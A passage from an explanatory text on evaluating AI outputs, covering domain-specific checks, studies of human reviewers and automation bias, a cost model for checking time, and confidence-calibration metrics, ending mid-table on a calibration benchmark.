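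Physicists check an answer's units. Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed, so an answer of mv³ must be wrong because it doesn't have the units of energy. An answer of mv² passes this check even though it is double the correct value. Chemists check that a reaction conserves atoms. The equation CO₂ → C + O₂ has one carbon atom and two oxygen atoms on each side, but carbon dioxide doesn't split into carbon and oxygen under ordinary room conditions. Conservation laws can rule out an answer, but a generator that has learned to balance equations can pass the check with a reaction that doesn't occur under the conditions in question.

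### Molecules that can't exist

Drug researchers use models to predict how a small molecule will fit into a protein. The usual score measures how close the prediction is to a structure found by experiment. If d₁ to d_N are the distances between the predicted and the true positions of the molecule's N atoms, the score is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD):

RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) ÷ N)

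Researchers commonly count a prediction as successful if the RMSD is at most 2 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a typical bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.

Suppose a model places 29 of a molecule's 30 atoms exactly right and the last one 3 ångströms from its true position. The RMSD is 3 ÷ √30, or about 0.55 ångströms, which is an excellent score. But the misplaced atom may have no bond to the rest of the molecule, or it may overlap an atom of the protein. If the model instead swaps two atoms that are 2.5 ångströms apart, the RMSD is still only about 0.65 ångströms, but the swap can turn part of the molecule into its mirror image. That makes it a different substance, which may have different effects in the body.

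*PoseBusters*, by Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2024), introduced a program that tests for such faults. It checks bond lengths and angles, the flatness of rings that have to be flat, the molecule's handedness and internal strain, and any overlap with the protein. The researchers applied it to five deep-learning methods and two older docking programs. The deep-learning methods often produced physically implausible structures, and none outperformed the older programs when a prediction had to be both close and physically valid. All five methods date from 2023 or earlier, but the weakness of RMSD as a score doesn't depend on the model.

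The validity tests have the opposite weakness, because a possible molecule passes all of them even if it is in the wrong part of the protein. A developer can also repair many invalid structures with a short simulation that relaxes strained bonds and pushes overlapping atoms apart, but this barely moves a molecule in the wrong place. An evaluator should use both kinds of test when the structure is known. For a new drug there is no known structure, so only the validity tests are available until someone determines it experimentally.

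### Forecasts before and after the event

Forecasters can check their predictions against what later happens, which takes a few days for hurricanes. They score a storm's predicted path by the distance between the predicted and actual positions of its centre at the same hour, and its predicted strength by the difference between predicted and actual maximum wind speed. A fair comparison between two forecasters uses the same storms at the same times, since some storms are much harder to predict than others.

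Google DeepMind's hurricane model did well by these measures in 2026. The meteorologist Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days. It predicted their strength about as well as the official forecasts did. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) adds that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

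Part of a season is a smaller sample than the number of forecasts suggests, because the 40 or so forecasts for a ten-day storm are no more independent than questions about the same filing. Mid-season scores are also provisional, because the center re-examines each storm's path afterwards. The center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools, so the official forecasts may already benefit from it, and the comparison is not between AI and people working without AI.

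Testing a model on past events is quicker than waiting for new ones, but a language model's training data may include the outcomes. Live forecasts avoid this problem if someone records them before the event and keeps the bad ones in the results.

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. Suppose the filings assistant gives a 70% chance that a company's revenue will grow next year and, in answer to another question, a 40% chance that it will not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. Whatever the true probability of growth is, the errors in the two forecasts must total at least ten percentage points. If the assistant bet according to its forecasts, a customer could sell it a bet that pays $1 if revenue grows for 70 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it does not for 40 cents. The assistant would spend $1.10 and receive exactly $1 whatever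 happened, so it would be certain to lose 10 cents.

Probabilities for related questions should also be consistent with each other. The chance that a company will go bankrupt by June can't be higher than the chance that it will go bankrupt by December. The chance that both revenue and profit will grow can't be higher than the chance that revenue will. A program can test thousands of related questions like this in minutes, but passing these tests is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. An assistant that gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance will always have its probabilities for yes and no add up to 100%, but its forecasts will be useless. Evaluators can only judge accuracy by comparing the probabilities with outcomes, using scoring rules designed for probabilities.

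### Which checks to run first

For the filings assistant, it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work. American regulators require listed companies to file financial statements in a machine-readable form that labels each figure, so a program can look up many answers directly. The table lists the available checks from least to most work.

| Check | Cost per answer | What a pass shows | What still gets through | Can the assistant pass without being right? |
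|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program checks the currency, units, year and rough size | Under a second | The answer has the right form | Any plausible wrong figure | Easily |
| A program searches the filing for the line the assistant quotes | Under a second | The line is in the filing | A real line about something else | Yes, by quoting an irrelevant line |
| A program checks totals and compares the figure with the labelled data | About a second, after days of setting up | The company reported this figure under this label | A label that doesn't fit the question | Rarely, if the program chooses the label |
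| Another model reads the cited page | Seconds, plus the model's fee | The page seems to support the answer | Convincing misreadings, and anything on other pages | Sometimes |
| A person reads the cited page | About three minutes | A reader thinks the page supports the answer | Whatever the reader misses, and anything on other pages | Sometimes |
| A person reads the whole filing | Hours | A reader found nothing that contradicts the answer | Whatever the reader misses | Less often |
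| The user waits for the next filing | Up to a year | The forecast came true | Lucky guesses | Yes, by luck |

Suppose the check of form rejects 40 of the 1,000 answers, all of them wrong, and the search for quoted lines rejects another 50, of which 45 are wrong. The labelled data then cover 560 of the remaining 910 answers. They match 500 of these, but two of the 500 are wrong because the user wanted a restated figure. They conflict with the other 60, of which 55 are wrong. That leaves 350 answers for a person to read, including 58 wrong ones. At three minutes each, this takes 17.5 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 1,000.

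The 500 matches account for 25 of the 32.5 hours saved. The first two checks removed 85 wrong answers but saved only 4.5 hours, because an answer that passes them still needs a reviewer. To save reviewers' time, the assistant's owner should look for checks that can confirm an answer as well as reject one.

A few slow checks can easily use up the time saved. If ten of the 350 answers are claims such as "The company disclosed no lawsuits", and each takes two hours of reading to check, those ten take longer than the other 340 together. No line in the filing can confirm or refute a remark that the outlook is "solid", so the owner has to ask an expert.

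## How well people catch errors, and how much checking pays

The domain checks left 350 of the filings assistant's answers for a person to read, and 58 of those were wrong. The reader will miss some of the 58 and reject some correct answers, so the final error rate depends on the reader as well as the assistant. It also depends on how much reading time per answer someone decides to pay for.

### Whether a reviewer must be able to do the task

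The person reading the answers may know much less about accounting than the people who wrote the filings, and so may miss errors. Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that doing a task and judging it often take the same skills. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it, and won't notice when other people do.

Dunning and Kruger's best-known evidence comes from asking students to estimate how well they had done on a test. On a logic test, the weakest quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, better than about 12% of the group, but estimated that they were at the 62nd. The strongest quarter scored at the 86th percentile and estimated that they were at the 68th. A graph of this pattern made the "Dunning–Kruger effect" famous.

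The Dunning–Kruger pattern can appear even if strong and weak students have equally little insight into their own ability. Suppose every student guesses the 65th percentile, because people tend to think they are a little above average. The weakest quarter will overestimate themselves by about 53 percentile points on average, and the strongest quarter will underestimate themselves by about 23. Luck exaggerates the pattern, since a student with an unlucky score looks both less able and more overconfident. Kruger and Dunning replied that luck alone would produce equally large errors at both ends, but the shared tendency to guess high explains why the errors are unequal. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, also explain the pattern without any difference in insight.

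McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the idea more directly by having 151 students and graduates solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence after each one. A separate set of puzzles measured skill, so a lucky score couldn't distort both measurements. The weaker solvers' confidence ratings distinguished less well between their right and wrong answers. But they used the information they had as well as the strong solvers did, and they were less confident overall. Differences in performance were enough to explain the famous Dunning-Kruger graph.

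This objection applies to people's estimates of their own rank, but not to a less famous experiment by Kruger and Dunning that is closer to reviewing. They asked 17 of the weakest students on a grammar test and 19 of the strongest to grade five other students' tests, each with 20 questions. The correlation between the grades and the true scores averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. The weak students' grades were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong students' by about 1.8. The experiment was small, but the result fits what McIntosh and colleagues found. People who lack the information to answer a question usually also lack the information to tell whether an answer is right. Language models show a similar link between solving and checking.

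The students who graded the grammar tests had to rely on what they already knew. When an assistant cites its source, though, a reviewer can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have produced themselves. For example, someone who couldn't have found a pension figure in a 200-page filing can still compare it with the cited line. But the reviewer does need whatever knowledge the sources leave out, such as which of two pension figures the question is about.

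### Doctors who saw wrong advice

Even reviewers who can do the task may accept a wrong answer that they would not have given themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half of the doctors got the suggestions unchanged, while the other half got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

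Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which suggestions each participant had seen. They gave marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants with unchanged suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged suggestions and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

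Every group in the trial used AI, so it did not test whether the doctors would have done better without it. On the three altered cases, one group had good advice and the other had bad advice, so part of the gap between them may come from lacking good advice rather than from trusting bad advice. The cases were fictitious, and few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time.

When a model does a task badly, people who use it can get worse results than people working without AI. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyses an experiment on management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a business problem that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got it right. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% got it right. A third group, which also received an overview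 of how to write prompts, took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors. Every doctor could consult ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions, which contained planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic lights. The lights seem more likely to have helped, since only they marked which cases needed a closer look.

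### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) directly measured how many errors reviewers notice. Its system uses three AI agents to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy, pacing and the use of examples. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, each at least two points from the original, and 26 of these were suitable for analysis. The reviewers knew that the system could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

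The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. A reader with the same overall rates would catch about 26 of the filings assistant's 58 wrong answers and wrongly reject about 29 of its 292 right ones. Wrong answers would still make up 11% of those the reader accepted, compared with 17% before checking. The reader might do better than this, because a revenue figure is easier to check than a score for pacing. The reviewers agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the system's scores, and a single researcher who had seen the system's comments set the reference scores. The planted errors stood out about as well when Dong and colleagues used averages of the reviewers' first ratings as the reference instead.

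The reviewers seldom changed their ratings, revising 21% of them where the system's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But in this experiment, reviewers who spotted a wrong score did not need to act, because their own rating was already on record. In many workplaces, by contrast, the assistant's answer goes out unless the reviewer changes it, so an error the reviewer notices but leaves alone does as much damage as one nobody noticed.

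The system also caught errors that the reviewers missed. A video on meiosis, a type of cell division, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 reviewers accepted the explanation, including one who said they didn't know enough to judge it.

### Reviewers who became faster and more accurate

When someone sues over a debt and the defendant never responds, the court can rule for the plaintiff without a trial, which is called a default judgment. The Superior Court of Los Angeles reviews up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year in debt cases. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, although a case file averages 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10%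 had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

The researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the evidence supports the date of the last payment. It first extracts relevant quotations and tables from the case file. A program then searches for each extract in the original documents and discards any it can't find. After that, the model writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links that open the cited page.

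In the experiment, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen half had the assistant. They judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly than the other half and took 25.9% less time. They saved the most time on requirements that meant searching through many pages, and little on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning.

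A student who copied a good assistant would score well, so better accuracy doesn't prove that people caught more errors. But students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes and did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Although these differences were not statistically significant, they suggest that the students were not just copying.

Worledge and colleagues' rates for each requirement also show where the improvement came from. The cases contained 89 unmet requirements in total for the students to find.

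| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirements caught | 67 of 89 | 75 of 89 |
| Met requirements wrongly rejected | About 11% | About 6% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Students with the assistant caught eight more defects, but six of these involved the same requirement, that the plaintiff not ask for more than the original complaint did. So the evidence that the assistant helps people find defects is much weaker than the evidence that it saves time and prevents wrongful rejections.

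Several differences could explain why these students did better with AI while the consultants did worse. The students' assistant was right about 87–98% of the time, depending on the requirement, and researchers had not planted its errors. The students could settle most questions by reading a quoted line, whereas no single line in a case description confirms a diagnosis or a business recommendation. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed. The students used the assistant for only a few hours, and Worledge and colleagues warn that reliance on it may grow over weeks or months.

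### How long to spend on a check

More time on a check catches more errors, but each extra minute finds fewer than the last. Lijo's model of checking time balances the two. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, and κ (kappa) the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. If the reviewer spends t minutes checking, the chance of finding an error that is there is:

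s = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

The expected cost of the draft in minutes, including the cost of missed errors, is then:

t + q × [s × R + (1 − s) × c]

At the start, each minute of checking has a chance of about q/κ of finding an error, and finding one saves c − R minutes. The check is therefore worth starting only if q × (c − R)/κ is greater than 1, or:

q > κ ÷ (c − R)

Lijo's example assumes that an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with later if the reviewer misses it. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above this threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(q ÷ threshold), where κ is the five minutes needed to find an error and q is the error rate. For an error rate of 10%, this gives about 12 minutes.

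| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A better assistant saves the reviewer time, but the finished work contains just as many errors (last column) until the assistant is good enough to use unchecked. Establishing that it is good enough takes hundreds of error-free audits. Making errors easier to find reduces both checking time and remaining errors. If links to the sources cut the average search from five minutes to two and a half, the best checking time for a 10% error rate falls to about eight minutes and the remaining errors fall to 0.42%.

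The threshold differs greatly between the two uses of the filings assistant described earlier. In a report for investors, a wrong figure takes about ten minutes to replace now but wastes 480 minutes later if it is left in. If a reader needs a minute on average to spot a wrong figure on the cited page, checking saves time whenever more than 0.2% of answers are wrong. For an analyst who is only choosing which companies to read about, a wrong figure wastes five minutes, which is less than it takes to replace, so checking never saves time.

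The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs introduce no new ones, and that the reviewer raises no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, sets the checking time in advance, and considers the later consequences of errors, even those that fall on other people. The formula for s implies that a reviewer who looks for long enough will find any error. This is the least realistic assumption, because the reviewers who accepted the mistake about meiosis might never have noticed it, however long they watched the video. Catching that kind of error requires a different reviewer or a source to check against.

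### The cost of too much trust

Reviewers rarely know the true error rate. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes it is 1%. In Lijo's example, the reviewer will then check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of the finished drafts will contain an error instead of 0.85%. The extra errors cost 45 minutes per draft on average, while the shorter check saves only 11.5, so the reviewer loses 33.5 minutes overall. If the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m and still does some checking, the loss is:

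κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes per draft, because they waste some time but let few errors through. Someone unsure of an assistant's error rate should therefore err towards checking too much. But the person who measures productivity may see only the time saved, since the harm from missed errors appears later and often falls on someone else.

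Lijo tested part of the model using AI agents, rather than people, as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures based on three companies' filings, and could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions gave the cost of each lookup and of each missed error. When 30% of the drafts contained a planted error and the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, Claude looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped.

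The model corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only because it hadn't looked. It nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the reviewer in Lijo's theory checks a little longer as the error rate rises. The result is relevant to using one model to check another, but it is not evidence of how people behave.

### Organising the review

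Four practices might help people catch more errors, though the evidence for them varies a great deal. The simplest is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the output. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, a researcher reports that both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. But a reviewer who works out every answer first saves little time by using an assistant. For the filings assistant, it makes sense to use this practice only for judgements, such as whether the outlook is "solid", and for a small sample of the other answers.

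The evidence for showing sources is good but indirect. The law students' assistant cited its evidence, but no group used the same assistant without citations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of citations. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which verifiable explanations reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations increased it. An assistant should therefore link each figure to the page it came from rather than rely on a paragraph of reasoning.

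Planting known errors is an established way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches, though none of these experiments tested whether it makes reviewers more careful. Suppose the owner of the filings assistant mixes 50 wrong answers into the reader's work over several weeks, and the reader catches 35. The estimated catch rate is 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. If the reader also rejects 41 of the assistant's own wrong answers, there were probably about 59, and the reader missed about 18. The owner has to keep a list of the planted answers so that none reaches a user.

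Easy errors make the catch rate look too high, as they do in tests of model checkers. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors that used another company's figure, but only 44–67% of other kinds. The planted errors should therefore match the mix of errors the assistant makes. They should also be rare, because a batch full of them may make a reader look more vigilant than usual. Lijo cites work on visual search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which found that people often miss items that seldom appear.

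Rotating reviewers has the weakest support, since none of these studies tested it. The argument for it is that someone who sees hundreds of correct answers may stop looking closely, and that a newcomer may know something the regular reviewer doesn't. But a newcomer also has to learn where the assistant tends to go wrong. The owner can find out which effect is larger by planting the same kinds of error for a regular reviewer and a newcomer and comparing their catch rates. With 50 errors each, a difference of less than about 18 percentage points could easily be chance.

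## Measuring whether stated confidence can be trusted

A reviewer who reads every answer from the filings assistant spends most of their time on correct answers. A confidence score, a stated probability from 0 to 1 that an answer is correct, could flag the doubtful ones, as the traffic lights did for the doctors. The score is useful only if low-scoring answers are wrong more often than the others.

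Suppose the assistant states its confidence in each of its 1,000 answers and uses just three values.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 250 | 190 | 76% |
| 0.60 | 150 | 70 | 47% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The assistant is overconfident at every confidence level. Its average confidence is 0.86, but only 80% of its answers are right. A reviewer could still use the scores, since more than half of the answers at 0.60 are wrong, compared with one in ten at 0.95.

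### Calibration and discrimination

Evaluators often measure calibration, the agreement between confidence and results, by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share right. They then average these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. With n for the number of answers in a bin and N for the total:

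ECE = sum over all bins of (n ÷ N) × |average confidence − share right|

The assistant's expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.133, or 0.06. The result can depend on the choice of bins. If an assistant is ten points too confident about half of its answers and ten points too cautious about the other half, putting all the answers in one bin gives an error of zero.

An assistant that is right 80% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.80 to every answer would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this is true of any constant equal to the overall accuracy. Such a score is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use it to decide which answers to read.

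For that, the reviewer needs discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

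The assistant's 800 right and 200 wrong answers form 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 90,800 pairs and ties in 49,400. Counting each tie as half, the area under the ROC curve is 0.72. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and giving every answer the same confidence has an area of 0.5, the same as chance.

The curve shows how the true-positive and false-positive rates change as the confidence threshold for accepting an answer falls. Accepting only the answers at 0.95 gives a true-positive rate of 67.5% and a false-positive rate of 30%. Also accepting those at 0.80 raises the rates to 91% and 60%.

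The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. At a confidence of 0.95, a right answer adds 0.0025 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The assistant's average is 0.1415. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the stated confidence is p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting an honest probability.

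A standard decomposition splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, b. The assistant's score is 0.0046 − 0.0231 + 0.16 = 0.1415. A constant confidence of 0.80 has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so it scores 0.16. By this measure, the assistant's overconfident confidence levels are better than the perfectly calibrated constant because they separate good answers from bad ones.

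### Where a confidence score comes from

One cheap score uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway while it writes. Multiplying them would penalise long answers, so developers usually take their geometric mean. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T:

token score = exp((ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 have a product of 0.68 and a token score of 0.88. Calculating the score requires these probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The score also measures how predictable the wording is, so a widespread misconception can score higher than an unusual truth. The choice of tokens also matters. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested the score on a small Gemma 2 model, mainly with reading questions. The area under the curve was 0.80 when the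 score was averaged over the answer alone and 0.64 when it included the formatting and a longer explanation.

A user without access to token probabilities can ask the same question ten times and take the share of the most common answer as the confidence. This works with any model but costs ten times as much as asking once. Differences in wording can make the measured confidence too low. Suppose four of the ten answers are "$4.18 billion", three are "$4,180 million", one is "4.18bn dollars" and two are "$4.31 billion". A program that compares the text finds 40% agreement, although 80% of the answers mean the same thing.

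Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers by meaning. A second model judges which answers are equivalent, and a formula measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. With c₁, c₂ and so on for each group's share:

semantic entropy = −(c₁ ln c₁ + c₂ ln c₂ + …)

The result is zero if all the answers mean the same thing. Here it is 0.50, but it would be 1.28 if each wording counted as its own group. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026), semantic entropy with ten samples had an average area of 0.61 on multiple-choice questions and 0.80 on trivia. The method fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time, as the filings assistant might if it always reads the wrong column.

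Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, reports a far higher area of 0.999 for a score based on ten repeated samples. But that score counts how many of the ten samples were right, so it can't be computed for a new question whose answer isn't known.

Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which needs no special access and hardly any extra computation. But models tend to use only a few high numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three open-weight models, and fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers got high numbers too. The model in Alves and Vermeersch's experiment used only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and a reviewer cannot use confidence to rank answers that share a value.

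A second model can be used to score an answer by disagreement without generating any text. Gorbett and Jana gave a second model the question and the finished answer and recorded the probability it assigned to each token of the answer. They combined these probabilities into perplexity, the reciprocal of the token score, which is high when the second model assigns the answer a low probability. If the second model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.01, the perplexity is 5.2, compared with 1.1 for the generator itself. The user needs token probabilities from the second model, but only text from the generator.

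On multiple-choice questions, perplexity had an average area of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a score based on the generator's own uncertainty. Perplexity did badly when both models lacked the same knowledge. For one pair of models answering trivia questions, its area was 0.42, worse than chance, while the generator's own uncertainty scored 0.85. The method can also penalise a right answer for unusual wording. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger ones.

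Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also take readings of its internal activity. Before a model chooses each token, it computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from this list whether the answer is right. With h for the hidden state, w for a list of weights and b for a constant:

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The expression w·h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. Alves and Vermeersch fitted the weights to about 75,000 marked answers, which took under two minutes once they had recorded the hidden states. Companies seldom give users access to the hidden states of commercial models. Training a probe also requires marked answers, and the probe may work less well on questions unlike those in its training data.

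Probes are much better at recognising which questions a model can answer than at picking the best of several answers to one question. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe for Qwen3-14B had an area under the curve of only 0.65 when it ranked answers to the same question. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as choosing the most common answer.

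### Correcting overconfidence

An evaluator with enough marked answers can correct overconfidence fairly easily. Suppose the owner of the filings assistant marked an earlier batch and found that 90% of answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 were right, 76% of those at 0.80 and 47% of those at 0.60. The owner replaces the three stated values with 0.90, 0.76 and 0.47. If the 1,000 new answers follow the same pattern, the ECE falls almost to zero and the Brier score falls from 0.1415 to 0.137. The area under the curve stays at 0.72 because the answers are still ranked in the same order by confidence.

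The owner has to test the new values on answers that weren't used to set them, because any set of values will look well calibrated on the answers that produced it. Values based on small groups of answers are also imprecise. If the earlier batch had 150 answers at 0.60, the replacement value of 0.47 could be off by eight points.

When confidence takes many different values, the owner can fit a curve instead of replacing them one by one. Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, T. It converts each confidence p into log-odds, divides by T and converts the result back into a new confidence p′:

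ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ T

A temperature above 1 pulls every value towards 0.5. With T at 1.3, the assistant's three values become 0.91, 0.74 and 0.58, and the Brier score is 0.139. The lowest value is still too high, and no temperature can fix it, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never moves a confidence across 0.5. Platt scaling can move it across because it also adds a constant to the log-odds. Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases, but it needs more marked answers.

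Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling to several sources of confidence for the same small model, which answered 81% of the questions correctly.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE before | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The same model, judging the answer separately | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
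| Probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

After scaling, every source had an ECE of 0.02 or less, and the probe had the best Brier score. Someone choosing by ECE before scaling would have rejected the probe in favour of the stated confidence or the model's separate judgement. Poor calibration is therefore a weaker reason to reject a source than poor discrimination, which scaling can't improve. The experiment tested only one model, with two billion parameters, and larger models may judge their own answers better.

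A correction that works on one kind of question can fail on another, because the right correction depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the filings assistant gets harder questions and answers only half of them correctly. Its right answers still receive the three confidence values in the same proportions as before, and so do its wrong ones, so discrimination hasn't changed and the area is still 0.72. But the answers that the owner relabelled 0.90 are now right only 69% of the time, those relabelled 0.76 only 44%, and those relabelled 0.47 only 18%. The ECE is 0.26, far worse than the 0.06 before the correction.

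Xi and colleagues saw a similar failure after fitting isotonic regression to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On new questions from the same set, the correction lowered the ECE from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other sets of factual questions, it lowered the average ECE only from 0.542 to 0.274. The model answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 26% of the questions in the other sets.

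A change of questions tends to harm the ranking of answers by confidence less than it harms the confidence values themselves. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe to six new sets of questions, its area under the curve fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The owner of the filings assistant could therefore use the same source of confidence for revenue and pension questions, but should mark a separate sample of each and fit a separate correction.

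### How well current models state their confidence

Developers publish little about the calibration of their models. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major models released since GPT-4 and found that GPT-4's report was the last to include calibration curves. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tests 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The four kinds of question are spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models give an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and are told that 25 means a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every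 question three times. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence, which matches their chance of being right, has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. This comparison is harsh because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser, even though the model is more accurate and just as well calibrated. A fairer comparison is with the score each model would get by always stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence, which is in the last column of this table.

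| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for a constant equal to accuracy |
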